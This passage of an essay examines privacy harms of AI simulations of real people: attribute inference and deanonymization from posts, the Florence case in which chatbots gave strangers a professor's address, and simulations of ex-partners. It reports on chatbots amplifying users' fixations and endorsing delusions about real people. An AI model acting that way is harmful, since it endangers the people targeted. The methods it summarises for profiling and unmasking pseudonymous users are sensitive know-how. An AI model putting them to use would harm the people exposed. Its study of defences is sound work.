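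The Stanford results partly address the criticism that simulations reduce people to types. When the simulations used only demographics, accuracy differed by 6.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted education groups. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced the difference to 2.7 points, about as large as the difference in how consistently the groups answered. Park and colleagues state that their findings do not show that simulated answers can or should replace human ones.

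However, the improvement came from collecting more personal data. The people whom a crude simulation represents worst would have to reveal the most to correct it, and some of them have good reasons to keep that information private. Consent lets each person choose between better representation and better privacy.

For that reason, Brooke wants consent to continue after people sign the form. She proposes a dashboard that notifies people when a study uses their data, summarizes the findings and lets them withdraw from future studies. She would also keep donated data in decentralized, noncommercial repositories. The Stanford participants can already withdraw, but they have little reason to consider withdrawing if they never hear about new uses of their data. A dashboard would help inform them of those uses, and could also show them new questions before anyone puts the questions to their simulations.

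Notifying participants for 25 years would carry its own risk, because someone would have to keep a working link between their names and their transcripts, which a thief or a curious insider would want. Many people would also stop reading the notices, as they do with other privacy messages. It would therefore make sense to ask participants for a new decision only when something important changes, such as the model, the people with access or the kind of question, and to treat silence as a refusal.

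## Strangers: inferring undisclosed traits and identities from posts

The adults in the Stanford study told an interviewer about their debts and depression, knowing that researchers would simulate them. A stranger on a web forum may have written only about baking, a broken boiler and the drive to work, but anyone who copies those posts into a language model can still ask the simulated stranger what they earn, whether they believe in God or whom they find attractive. The replies depend partly on attribute inference, which means using what people have written or done to guess facts they have not disclosed. In their classification of AI privacy incidents, Mireshghallah and Li list the victim of such guessing as a bystander, because the victim is usually not the person using the model.

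### How a commute reveals a city

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pseudonymous forum user who complains about a nasty intersection on the way to work, where they always get stuck waiting for a hook turn. The user doesn't name a place, but GPT-4 named Melbourne. A hook turn is a way of turning right from the left-hand lane, and Melbourne is the city best known for it. The mention of a commute suggests that the user lives there rather than having visited once.

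A well-traveled reader could have worked this out too. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) explains that a message may contain very little information about the trait, and that the model supplies the rest from general knowledge and population patterns. In the hook turn example, the general knowledge is a fact about traffic. When a model guesses someone's income from their job and a complaint about rent, it relies on what such people usually earn, so the guess may be wrong for that person.

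### What researchers have measured

Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They spent about 112 hours reading the comments and labeling whichever of eight traits they could work out: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. Nine language models then guessed the same traits from the comments alone. GPT-4 did best, with a first guess that matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time and a match among its first three guesses 95.2% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 98% for sex to 63% for income. The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and worked 240 times as fast.

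The 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, who could be wrong. A Reddit user who lied about their age would have misled both. The researchers also chose forums where people tend to reveal personal details and left out labels they were unsure of, so the task was probably easier than it would be with a random stranger.

In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) checked a model's guesses against the age and sex that 208 Reddit users had displayed in a tag beside their username. The guesses were based on 93,591 comments by these users, with direct statements of age or sex filtered out. Their system guessed 81% of ages and 89% of sexes correctly, counting an age range as correct if it contained the declared age. A simpler method, taken from Staab and colleagues, scored 92% overall but failed for seven users whose comment histories were too long for the model.

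Both methods used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so current models can probably do better. According to *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), larger models generally infer traits more accurately than smaller ones from the same family, though a small model from one family can beat a larger one from another. Models are less accurate on narrower questions. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) tested four models on inferring people's occupations from 50 tweets per person, and accuracy fell as the categories became finer.

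Neither Staab and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues tested guesses about health, religion or sexuality, so the high scores they report are weak evidence of how well a model can guess the traits people most want to keep private.

### What people can do before they post

Removing names and places from a post before publishing it only partly protects the writer. Staab and colleagues tested a commercial Microsoft tool that deleted the locations, names, ages, dates and numbers it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from 86% to 55%, because the tool left regional expressions and other indirect clues in place.

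Changing only the most revealing posts may work better. For a typical guess, Khan and colleagues' system relied on about 3% of a person's posts, or about a dozen in a history of 450 comments. Removing those posts reduced the system's success much more than removing the same number at random. Someone who knew which dozen comments gave away their age could rewrite them and keep the rest, although the remaining comments might still contain weaker clues.

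*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines two defenses. One rewrites the words in a post that contribute most to a model's guess about its author. The other adds a short string of text that makes a model likely to refuse when someone asks it for the author's traits. Together they cut the accuracy of open models' guesses from around 50% to below 5%. Finding a suitable string requires access to the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words, so Yan and colleagues could use only the rewriting for closed models such as GPT-4o.

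For models that answer anyway, Yan and colleagues offer a string that leads the model to a wrong answer, such as the wrong sex. This hides the truth from whoever is asking, but a simulation that confidently misdescribes the person who wrote the posts may bother them almost as much as an accurate one would.

Both defenses have to be in place before a post is published, so they don't protect the years of posts that most people already have online. Yan and colleagues designed the string to block requests for someone's traits. A request to answer as that person is quite a different prompt, and it is unclear whether the string would block it.

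### Putting a name to an account

Many people write about an illness or a bad marriage under a pseudonym so that readers learn the story without learning whose it is. In terms of contextual integrity, withholding their name is one of the conditions under which they share the story. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested how well AI agents with web access could find the real name behind a pseudonym.

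Researchers selected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities they knew because the users' profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers and gave an AI agent a description of each person based on their posts. The agent correctly identified 226 of them, or 67%. It named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no answer in almost all the others, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

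The researchers warn that these profiles were "much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts". People who link to their LinkedIn page may mention their work more freely than people who are trying to stay anonymous. A smaller test involved people with more reason to expect anonymity. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with scientists about how they use AI, and the researchers ran their agent on 33 who had discussed their past research. The agent named 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine of these names correct, though they could not fully verify them.

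A search can also start from a known person and look for their pseudonymous account. Lermen and colleagues gave a different system 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. It found the right account for 45% of the profiles, and 99% of the matches it proposed were correct. An older method that did not use language models found the right account for 0.1%. Conditions were again favorable, since every profile had a matching account in the pool.

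This second kind of search could make a simulation far more intrusive. A user simulating a coworker might have only work messages, which reveal little about the coworker's health or marriage. If the user also finds the account where the coworker writes about those subjects, the simulation can draw on its posts and reveal to a colleague what the coworker had told only strangers.

People who post more are easier to identify. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films in two sets of communities, the system had to match each person's posts in one set with their posts in the other. At 90% precision, it matched 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

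The agent can also cause harm when it names the wrong person, because a simulation built on the result attaches that person's name to someone else's confessions.

Lermen and colleagues withheld their code and prompts. They suggest that platforms restrict bulk access to posts and that AI companies monitor their models for misuse. But they doubt that the companies can reliably block such searches, because each step resembles ordinary summarizing or searching.

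### Guesses that look like answers

A system that profiles someone can cite the posts behind each guess, so a reader can check them. For each trait, Khan and colleagues' system gives a value, a confidence score, the posts it relied on and a label for the evidence, which can be "none". Two people reviewed 100 sets of posts without knowing whether the system had cited them or the researchers had picked them at random. They judged that the cited posts supported the guess 85% of the time, compared with 33% for the random ones.

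Monteiro and colleagues built a similar display for people's own ChatGPT histories. In their main illustration, a woman asks for help with a sick-leave note, and the software infers with 78% confidence that she may feel pressure to work while ill, linking to the messages behind the inference. Eighteen regular users judged 215 such inferences about themselves. They reacted with curiosity more often than distress, but most found at least one inference uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because it was right about something they did not want the system to infer. Unlike simulated strangers, these users had chosen to take part and could see the inferences, so their fairly relaxed reaction is weak evidence of how strangers would feel.

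A simulation presents an inference as a first-person sentence instead of a value with a confidence score and a citation. Suppose a user copies a woman's posts from a local running forum and asks the simulation whether she is religious. It replies that she grew up going to church but isn't really a believer anymore. The model may have based this on a post in which she felt out of place at her niece's baptism. It may have relied on a stereotype about people of her age in her town, many of whom would say the same. Or it may have had no evidence and answered only because it was told to stay in character, and people usually answer such questions. The user would read the same sentence in all three cases, written with her spelling and sense of humor.

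A simulated reply is hard to interpret even when the evidence behind it is good. If a user asks a simulated man whether he is gay, the model may produce a "no" because his posts suggest that he isn't, or because they suggest that he is and would deny it. Unlike a profile, which is a guess about what is true of a person, a simulation is a guess about what the person would say, and on intimate subjects the two often differ. Many people would refuse to discuss their desires with a stranger, so the most accurate reply would often be a refusal, which the user would probably regard as a failure of the simulation.

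A careful user could ask the model to drop the character and list the posts that support its answer, then look them up. This would expose some made-up claims, but the user would first have to doubt a reply designed to sound like the person.

Such replies are wrong more often on some subjects than on others. *PrivacyReasoner* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated Hacker News users' comments on privacy news from their past comments. Another model then sorted the concerns in the real and simulated comments into 14 types, such as data leaks or lack of consent. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the simulations scored 0.473, compared with 0.335 for a version given no information about the individual. The personal history helped, but the simulated comments still often raised different concerns from the real ones. These opinions, which the users had chosen to express in public, should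 be easier to predict than a faith or an illness they had never mentioned.

### When a 90% accurate guesser is usually wrong

Rare traits are a problem even for a model that is usually right. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 50 have a certain illness. A model guesses who has it, and is right about 90% of the people who do and 90% of those who don't.

| Model's guess | Has the illness | Does not have it | Total |
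|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model flags 140 people, of whom 45 (32%) have the illness. The other two thirds or so are healthy, even though the model classifies 90% of the whole group correctly. Healthy people so outnumber sick people that a 10% error rate among them produces more wrong guesses than there are sick people in the group. If half the group had the illness, 90% of the people the same model flagged would have it.

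Someone who simulates a single stranger sees only one of the 140 yeses, so nothing prompts them to think about the 95. They may also have chosen this person because they already suspected something. If they had good independent grounds for the suspicion, the yes is more likely to be correct. But if they mentioned the suspicion when setting up the simulation, the model may just be repeating it, as it did with the label "blame-shifter".

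The same arithmetic applies to finding names. In the Hacker News test, the agent could in principle identify the person behind every account. When most accounts have no match, a system has to withhold an answer more often to avoid naming the wrong people. Lermen and colleagues used Reddit histories to calculate how their system would perform if only one person in 10,000 had a match. To keep 90% of its answers correct, it could identify only about 9% of the people who did have a match, but those people would still be at risk.

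### Can an inference violate privacy?

Philosophers disagree about whether a user can violate a stranger's right to privacy by correctly guessing an undisclosed trait or identity using only posts that the stranger freely published.

The opposing view goes back to Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued in 1975 that people can waive their right to privacy by accident. If you leave a private picture where visitors can hardly avoid seeing it, they don't wrong you by looking. In *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (2018), Rumbold and Wilson reject her reasoning, which they think would also cover anything a visitor could work out from the picture.

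Their main real-world example is Radar, an app that the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched in 2014. It scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress. The charity did not tell the people whose tweets it scanned or ask their permission. It said the tweets were public, "so user privacy is not an issue". Many people on Twitter disagreed, and Samaritans permanently withdrew the app nine days after launch.

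Rumbold and Wilson argue that a person waives a right only by intending to. They imagine Annabel, a famous actress who posts her DNA online to promote medical research, not realizing that it reveals a rare disorder she wants to keep secret. Brian, a researcher, spots the disorder and tells the newspapers. Annabel meant to publish her DNA but not her diagnosis, so in their view she kept her right over the diagnosis and Brian violated it.

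They accept the awkward consequence that if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and deduced her illness from her stories, the effort alone would infringe her privacy, even if he told nobody. They soften this with three qualifications. People have no duty to avoid conclusions they cannot help drawing. The duty applies only when they have reason to think that the person wants to keep the fact private. An infringement can also be justified. For example, someone who realizes that their sister has lost her job may tell the family so that they can help her.

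Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite view, the Inference Principle, which holds that anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one of his examples, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without realizing that this reveals that his kidneys are failing. Tom legitimately learned about dialysis from a textbook and about Smith's treatment from Smith, so Mainz asks how combining the two could be wrong. He adds that most philosophers doubt that merely thinking something can violate someone's rights.

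Mainz also objects to what Rumbold and Wilson's theory would demand. Suppose Tim knows that owners of a certain pickup truck tend to vote Republican, and his neighbor Jones, who owns one, wants to keep his vote private. If Tim knows he could not stop himself from inferring how Jones votes, he would apparently have a duty to look away from the truck, or to put his fingers in his ears when Jones talks about it. Mainz questions their claim that nobody can waive a right by accident, too. On some theories, consent is an act of communication, and people can communicate things unintentionally.

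The truck objection works well against a duty to avoid thoughts that simply occur to people. It is much weaker against a duty not to paste a stranger's posts into a chatbot and ask about their sexuality, because people can easily refrain from doing that. Mainz would still defend someone who did it, since he finds nothing wrong with a version of his example in which Tim deliberately trains a model to predict Jones's vote. But a vote is a fairly mild secret. If Tim had trained the model to find out whether Jones had HIV, many people who saw no harm in the original example would probably object.

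Mainz mentions another challenge from the philosopher Lauritz Munch, who sees no relevant difference for privacy between learning a fact with an X-ray device and learning it by statistical inference. Mainz replies that the inference is acceptable when it starts from legitimately obtained information. This reply will persuade only those who already think that permission to have one fact extends to everything that can be inferred from it. Nissenbaum's example of the retailer that inferred its customers' pregnancies from their purchases is a reason to doubt that permission extends that far.

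Rumbold and Wilson therefore have the better argument when someone deliberately asks about a trait that the stranger obviously wants to keep private. Their theory also allows exceptions, such as when a friend reads someone's posts closely because they fear a suicide attempt.

Neither theory offers much protection to people the model guesses wrongly about. Mainz assumes that the inference is correct and finds it strange to call a false belief a violation of privacy. Rumbold and Wilson are also concerned with facts that people want to hide. In the illness example, 95 healthy people have no such fact to hide, yet someone may now treat them as sick.

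### A right to reasonable inferences

In 2019, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study the law and ethics of technology at Oxford, argued that European data protection law gives people less control over what companies infer about them than over the data they supply. They proposed a "right to reasonable inferences", which would cover inferences, true or false, that threaten someone's privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but affect important decisions.

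Before making such an inference, an organization would have to justify it by explaining why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person concerned could then challenge the inference if they thought it unreasonable.

The example of the woman on the running forum shows how demanding this would be. Posts about running are a poor basis for inferring her religion, a stranger's curiosity does not make her religion relevant, and no one has shown that a model's answers in her voice are reliable on the subject. An employer that questioned simulations of job applicants about their health would face the same problems. The right would apply more naturally to the employer, because its decisions matter to the applicants.

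The proposal fits private users less well because Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote it for organizations that process data about many people and can document their methods. A private user who questions a simulated stranger doesn't document how they reached an inference, and the real person cannot challenge an inference they don't know about.

Testing reliability can also harm privacy. To prove that it can guess people's sexuality accurately, a company needs a group of people whose sexuality it already knows, so the rule could encourage it to collect the information that the rule should protect. Regulators could avoid this by first considering the basis and purpose of an inference. If guessing someone's sexuality from their posts is unacceptable for the purpose in question, the company has no reason to test how accurate its guesses are.

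## Stalking: the Florence case and private uses that resemble it

Someone who questions a simulation of a stranger may never approach the real person, but James Florence Jr., an information technology worker from Plymouth, Massachusetts, simulated a woman he knew in order to send strangers to her. She was a university professor he had met through a mutual friend, and he had been to parties at her house, according to Plymouth Independent's *Plymouth man allegedly cyberstalked professor online for years*.

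*Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025) describes Florence's cyberstalking of more than a dozen women from 2008 to 2024. He knew them personally, and two were minors when he began. He used 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms to impersonate and harass them, broke into their accounts, and posted thousands of fake sexual images and details such as home addresses. In the professor's case, he also programmed at least three chatbots to hold sexual conversations with strangers and tell them how to contact or find her.

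Florence pleaded guilty in April 2025 to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material. On July 23, Judge Richard Stearns sentenced him to nine years in prison, as the prosecutor had recommended, and ten years of supervised release. The Plymouth Independent reports that his lawyer had asked for 57 months. It is hard to tell from the sentence how seriously the judge took the chatbots, because they involved only one of the women and the child abuse material carried a sentence of up to 20 years, compared with five for each cyberstalking count, according to the prosecutors' earlier announcement, *Man Who Cyberstalked More Than a Half Dozen Women* (2025).

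### What the chatbots added

Florence admitted the details in an *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025). The chatbots ran on two platforms between about September 2023 and July 2024. According to court records quoted in 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform*, the information he gave them included the professor's date of birth, address, job, hobbies and usual clothes, her husband's name and the date of her mother's death. If a stranger asked where the professor lived, a chatbot could give her real address and add "Why don't you come over?"

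By February 2023, Florence had already posted the victim's address on a website for shaming women, along with her phone number, her driver's license and a photo of her home. Strangers emailed and texted her, and some threatened to send the fake images to her coworkers or students unless she made sexual pictures for them. The statement of facts attributes those messages to the website posts and does not identify any message or visit that resulted from a chatbot.

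Impersonation without AI can also bring strangers to someone's home. A 2022 appeals court ruling, reproduced on FindLaw as *United States of America v. Ho Ka Terence Yung*, describes how Yung took revenge on an alumni interviewer after Georgetown's law school rejected him. He placed sexual ads while posing as members of the interviewer's family, and strange men came to the family's home in the early hours of three consecutive mornings.

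The chatbots mainly added automation. Yung had to write his ads and give instructions to a man who answered one. Florence's chatbots could talk to any number of strangers without his involvement, and each stranger got an invitation that seemed personal. People on such platforms generally know they are talking to software, so many would have taken the address for fiction. But some might have assumed that the woman had made the chatbot herself and meant the invitation.

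The danger depended little on how closely the simulation resembled the professor. Florence supplied facts about her life, not samples of her writing, and he invented her interest in meeting strangers. A false invitation with her real address attached to it was enough to endanger her. One of the platforms banned images of real people, including people the user knew, but the rule evidently did not stop him.

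### The elements of cyberstalking

The federal offense, set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, has three elements:

- **Intent.** The defendant means to kill, injure, harass or intimidate another person, or places them under surveillance for one of those purposes.
- **Course of conduct.** The defendant uses the internet, the mail or another such service for at least two acts with a continuing purpose.
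- **Fear or distress.** The conduct puts the person in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or it causes substantial emotional distress. An attempt to cause such distress also counts, as does conduct that would reasonably be expected to cause it.

Florence's conduct met all of them easily. He sent the professor photos of her own stolen underwear, linked her real Twitter account to similar posts, and wrote on a fake profile of her that her exposure was permanent. He used at least 30 accounts against her alone. She deleted her Twitter account and received dozens of distressing messages and calls. Another woman became nervous about going to the grocery store in case someone there thought they had talked to her online. A third was scared to walk home from work at night.

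Because Florence pleaded guilty, no court decided whether the chatbots alone would have been enough for a stalking conviction. Making three of them meets the requirement of at least two acts, and anyone would expect them to distress the professor. Intent is less simple, because the court in Yung's case read the statute narrowly to protect free speech. It held that to "harass" someone means to distress them by threats, intimidation or something similar, and that to "intimidate" them means to make them fear death or injury. Under a broader reading, the law might punish people for repeatedly complaining to a politician. But the court treated Yung's incitement of sexual violence at the family's home as clearly covered. A chatbot that gives a woman's address to strangers during a sexual conversation is close to that, so the chatbots alone would probably have been enough.

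### When the simulated person never finds out

Florence also acted in ways his victims could not see. He set up alerts for changes to two women's biographical details on a website that collects personal data, and he searched Google about 1,100 times for another woman's name together with sexual insults and similar terms. Investigators found that his version of My AI, a chatbot in Snapchat, looked strikingly like the professor in one of her photos. The statement of facts does not describe what he discussed with it.

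Suppose a man privately talks to a simulation of his ex-girlfriend every night. He keeps it updated with her posts about her new gym, her new friends and her summer plans. He asks it where she would go on Saturday and how she would react if he walked up to her. He has not contacted her since the breakup.

He probably meets the course-of-conduct requirement, since he goes online night after night to collect her posts and question the simulation. The law does not require him to send her a message.

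Intent is the main obstacle to a conviction. The statute covers surveillance only when the person watching intends to kill, injure, harass or intimidate. A man who misses his ex, or hopes to win her back, does not necessarily intend any of these. But his chats with the simulation are a written record that could prove he does, for example if he asks it what would frighten her.

The requirement of fear or distress is also hard to meet, because she doesn't know about the simulation. A prosecutor could argue that his conduct "would be reasonably expected to cause" distress, since most people would be upset to discover it. His lawyer could reply that nobody would expect distress from something he took care to hide.

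Earlier cases are of limited help because they involved people who wanted an audience. In *United States of America versus Justin Gregory Jubert* (Stewart, 2025), the court upheld the conviction of Jubert, who had threatened a former boss and his family from six Facebook accounts. It found intent partly because he made sure that his victims saw his posts. He reacted to the family's posts and comments more than 200 times, and each reaction sent them a notification. The man with the simulation keeps it from his ex. Without evidence that he means to threaten or hurt her, a conviction for cyberstalking seems unlikely.

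She has still lost something. She posted about a gym class to tell her friends about her week, and he uses the post to predict where he could find her. No information has reached anyone new, so Nissenbaum's proposed sixth element, use, matters here. Looking at her profile is less intrusive than simulating her, because the profile shows him only what she chose to post. The simulation combines years of private messages with details of her current life and produces answers about things she has not posted or has not yet done.

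Those answers may be wrong. An error about her Saturday may only waste his time, but one about her reaction could be worse for her. If the simulated ex is as agreeable as the simulation in the Personal Imitation Game, it could convince him that she would be pleased to see him.

### Is it stalking?

British law has no definition of stalking. According to *Not What I Would Have Pictured Stalking to be or Look Like*, a study of young people in Wales, people there generally understand it as conduct that is "Fixated, Obsessive, Unwanted and Repetitive". The man's conduct fits this description fairly well. He returns to the simulation every night and keeps it up to date, and his ex would presumably not want him to. He also continues a form of intimacy that she ended. Critics object that "fixated" and "obsessive" are subjective. His case illustrates the problem, since many people think about an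 ex every day for months without doing anything wrong.

*Impact of Perpetrator and Victim Gender on Perceptions of Stalking Severity* gives a narrower account, in which stalking requires a pattern of intrusive behavior, an open or implied threat, and fear in the victim. It reports that most legal definitions include these three elements. On this account he is not a stalker, because she has received no threat and feels no fear.

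*Characteristics and Consequences of Intimate and Non-Intimate Partner Stalking in Lithuania* asked participants which of 31 stalking behaviors they had experienced, in four groups: surveillance, life invasion, intimidation and interference. The man's behavior is mostly surveillance, but his ex could not report a simulation she didn't know about. Surveys of victims would therefore miss this use of simulations even if it became common.

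"Monitoring" describes what he does better than "stalking" because it doesn't assume a threat, but his behavior is still a reason for concern. Ex-partners make up 45% of stalkers by one estimate in the study of perceptions, though other estimates put acquaintances and strangers at a similar level. Stalking by ex-partners also carries the highest risk of violence, yet people are often reluctant to recognize it and may excuse nonviolent behavior soon after a breakup. Friends who learn about the simulation might therefore dismiss it as heartbreak.

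Research on technology-facilitated abuse, the use of digital tools to control, watch or harm a partner, has closely studied spyware and other forms of surveillance. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) extends this research to chatbots by examining how well they answer survivors who ask for help, but it does not examine abusers who simulate their victims.

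### The case that simulation replaces contact

A defender of private simulation could argue that every message the man sends to the simulation is one that his ex does not receive. If he messages the simulation at two in the morning and the urge to write to her has passed by breakfast, she is better off. People have long written unsent letters to former lovers for much the same reason. On this view, taking the simulation away might even make him more likely to contact her.

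The closest evidence comes from people who simulated someone who had died. A man named Barbeau used the service Project December to simulate his dead fiancée, and *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) reports that the chatbot gave him comfort and a sense of farewell. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) quotes a user who compared such conversations to talking at a grave. But another user, who had made a bot of a family dog, said it "made me miss her", and someone else warned a bereaved man that a bot of his girlfriend could "eclipse" his memory of her.

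Unlike a mourner, a man who misses his ex more after each session can go and find her. The evidence from bereavement is therefore weakest on whether he will try to find her, which is the question that matters most to her. The trial of the breakup chatbot overit does not settle this either, because a man who feels less distressed may still want to know where she is.

### The case that simulation feeds fixation

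The opposite view is that a simulation keeps the man's attention on his ex and helps him prepare to approach her. She could block his number or tell him to stop, but the simulation always answers. Alan Underwood, a psychologist at Britain's National Stalking Clinic, describes chatbots in general as an outlet with "very little risk of rejection or challenge" that echoes and amplifies a person's own ideas.

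Underwood was speaking to Dupré for *AI Delusions Are Leading to Domestic Abuse, Harassment, and Stalking*, an investigation for the news site Futurism that identified at least ten cases in which chatbots had fed a user's fixation on a real person. In one case, a man began using ChatGPT as a therapist in 2024, when he and his fiancée were having difficulties. He was soon spending hours a day entering what she said and did, and he sent her screenshots of responses that diagnosed her with personality disorders. She said he had never been abusive before, but he became violent, and after moving out he posted intimate images of her and videos about stabbing her.

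A Florida case from 2026 is closer to rehearsal. IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'* reports that a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT about his ex-girlfriend's interests and the places she went. He then described waiting for her outside her gym with flowers and killing her if she rejected him. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. A sheriff's deputy who read his messages saw "rehearsal and planning" in them rather than vague outbursts. The man pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking and two other charges and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he did not own the guns he had written about.

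The chats clearly did not replace contact with his ex. He kept calling and texting her from new numbers after she blocked him, and he demanded to know why a man had commented on her TikTok video, according to Hindustan Times' *Goldman analyst arrested after telling ChatGPT he wanted to murder ex-girlfriend*. It is less clear whether the chats made him more dangerous. The deputy's file did not include ChatGPT's replies, so it could not show whether the chatbot encouraged him or tried to talk him out of it.

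Court cases show a similar pattern, with the same uncertainty about cause. Court Watch's *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says* describes the prosecution of Brett Dadig, who called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend". He later pleaded guilty to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and threats, according to *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, 2026). A woman suing OpenAI alleges that her former boyfriend turned to ChatGPT to process their breakup, and that it supported his delusions and portrayed her as manipulative. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* reports her claim that he sent dozens of false psychological reports about her to her family, friends and colleagues. These are allegations, and the man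 may have become dangerous without a chatbot.

In all of these accounts, the chatbot talked about the other person, not as them. A simulated ex could be less harmful than a flattering confidant if it argued with the user as the real ex would. It could also be more harmful, because its approval would seem to come from the one person whose approval the user wants.

### What nobody has measured

Nobody appears to have studied over time whether people who simulate a living ex contact or watch the real person more often or less often. Broader research on how people use language models during breakups is also at an early stage, and Ungless and Sastry (2026) describe their analysis in *I'm Thinking of Ending Things* as exploratory.

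The known cases are a biased sample because journalists or the police learned of them when something went wrong. A man who talked to a simulation for a month, left his ex alone and then lost interest would not appear in any court file. The happy users who talk to reporters are no more representative, and their exes rarely get to say whether the unwanted messages stopped.

A useful study would recruit people soon after a breakup and record how often they contacted the ex or checked the ex's profiles. It would compare those who used a simulation of the ex with similar people who did not. Researchers would ideally also ask the exes, because users may not admit to everything they do. Randomly assigning people to simulate an ex would show more clearly whether simulation affects this behavior, but it would be hard to justify unless the exes agreed, since they would bear much of the risk.

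Until such a study exists, it is reasonable to think that simulation replaces contact for some people and prepares others for it. The man in the example does not seem to be letting go, because saying goodbye to his ex does not require information about her new gym or her plans for Saturday.

### Signs that a rehearsal has become monitoring

Someone practicing one difficult conversation and someone tracking an ex can use the same software, but they use it differently in ways that the user, a friend or sometimes the provider can observe. The signs in the table are inferred from the definitions and cases, and nobody has tested them as predictors of stalking.

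| What to look at | Single rehearsal | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | Old messages or a description from memory | Posts, photos or news about the ex since the breakup |
| Questions | What to say and how to take a refusal | Where the ex goes, whom they see, when they are alone |
| Occasion | A conversation that the ex expects or has agreed to | No planned conversation, or the ex has blocked the user |
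| A simulated refusal | The user accepts that the ex might refuse | The user corrects or restarts the simulation until it agrees |
| Predictions | The user does not check them | The user compares them with what the ex actually did |
| Ending | The user stops after the conversation | Sessions continue and take the place of sleep or friends |

Adding new source material and asking about the ex's movements are stronger signs of stalking than frequent use, since a lonely person may talk to a simulation every night for weeks without watching anyone. Checking the simulation's predictions is the most worrying sign in the table, because the user can do it only by watching the real person.

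Some people have good reasons to ask the same questions as a stalker. A woman who has left a violent partner may want to predict where he will be on Saturday so that she can stay away. A provider that sees only her question could mistake her for a stalker. The next question will often make the difference clear, because she will ask how to avoid him, while a man planning to approach someone will ask what to say when he gets there.

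Threats, talk of weapons, or a plan to wait for someone who has refused contact are urgent even in a first session. The Florida man's plan to wait outside the gym would have been just as alarming if he had described it only once.

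## Why an accurate simulation can harm as much as an inaccurate one

A man who asks a simulation of his ex where she will be on Saturday is more dangerous if the simulation is accurate. But Florence's chatbots put a woman in danger with a false invitation. Better models could therefore reduce some harms to the people they simulate and increase others.

Helen, an office worker, learned last spring that she had epilepsy. She stopped driving, missed several Mondays while she got used to the medication, and told only her sister. Two coworkers noticed the changes, and each built a simulation of her from his work chats with her. One asked the simulated Helen whether she had epilepsy, and the other asked whether she had a drinking problem. Both got the reply "yeah, since spring. please don't tell anyone". Only the answer about epilepsy is true, but both sound like Helen, and neither coworker can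 tell from the reply whether his answer is true.

### The false answer

The coworker who asked about drinking now has a false belief about Helen, and he may act on it without telling her. He might advise their manager not to send her to meet a client, and she would notice only that someone else got the trip. Such mistakes can be common, since even a model that is usually right will wrongly attribute a rare condition to many people.

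The reply also attributes words to Helen, so unlike a rumor, it makes her appear to be the source of the claim that she drinks. Anyone who takes it for a real message will think that she has a drinking problem, confided in a coworker, and asked him to hide it. They may blame her for the secrecy as much as for the drinking.

*Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) describes how severely someone can be punished for words they didn't say. In 2016, an edited video of a speech by Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, then governor of Jakarta, left out one word, which made him seem to criticize the Koran rather than his opponents' use of it. He lost the governorship and went to prison for blasphemy. A screenshot of a chat is weaker evidence than a video of a speech, but this one could harm Helen even if only her manager believed it.

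If Helen hears about the reply, she has to defend herself. Rini and Cohen use the term "illocutionary harm" for what people suffer when someone illegitimately forces them to say something they would rather not say. They illustrate it with a legend, almost certainly untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson is losing a congressional race and orders an aide to spread a rumor that his opponent has sex with pigs. When the aide objects that nobody will believe it, Johnson replies that he wants to make the man deny it. Rini and Cohen regard this as a harm in its own right, beyond any embarrassment or damage to reputation.

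A politician can at least deny a rumor at a press conference. Helen doesn't know who has seen the reply, and if she wrote to the whole office to deny being an alcoholic, she would mostly be spreading the story to people who had never heard it.

Helen might even begin to doubt herself. Rini and Cohen cite an experiment in which people who saw faked video of themselves cheating in a gambling game were willing to sign false confessions, and many invented reasons why they might have cheated. If the coworker told Helen she had sent him the message after an office party, she might wonder whether she had made a joke about drinking. However, the experiment used video, and Helen can check her phone to see whether she sent the message.

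### The true answer

The epilepsy answer also attributes words to Helen that she never said, but what it reveals about her health is true. It might seem that she can complain only about her coworker's manners.

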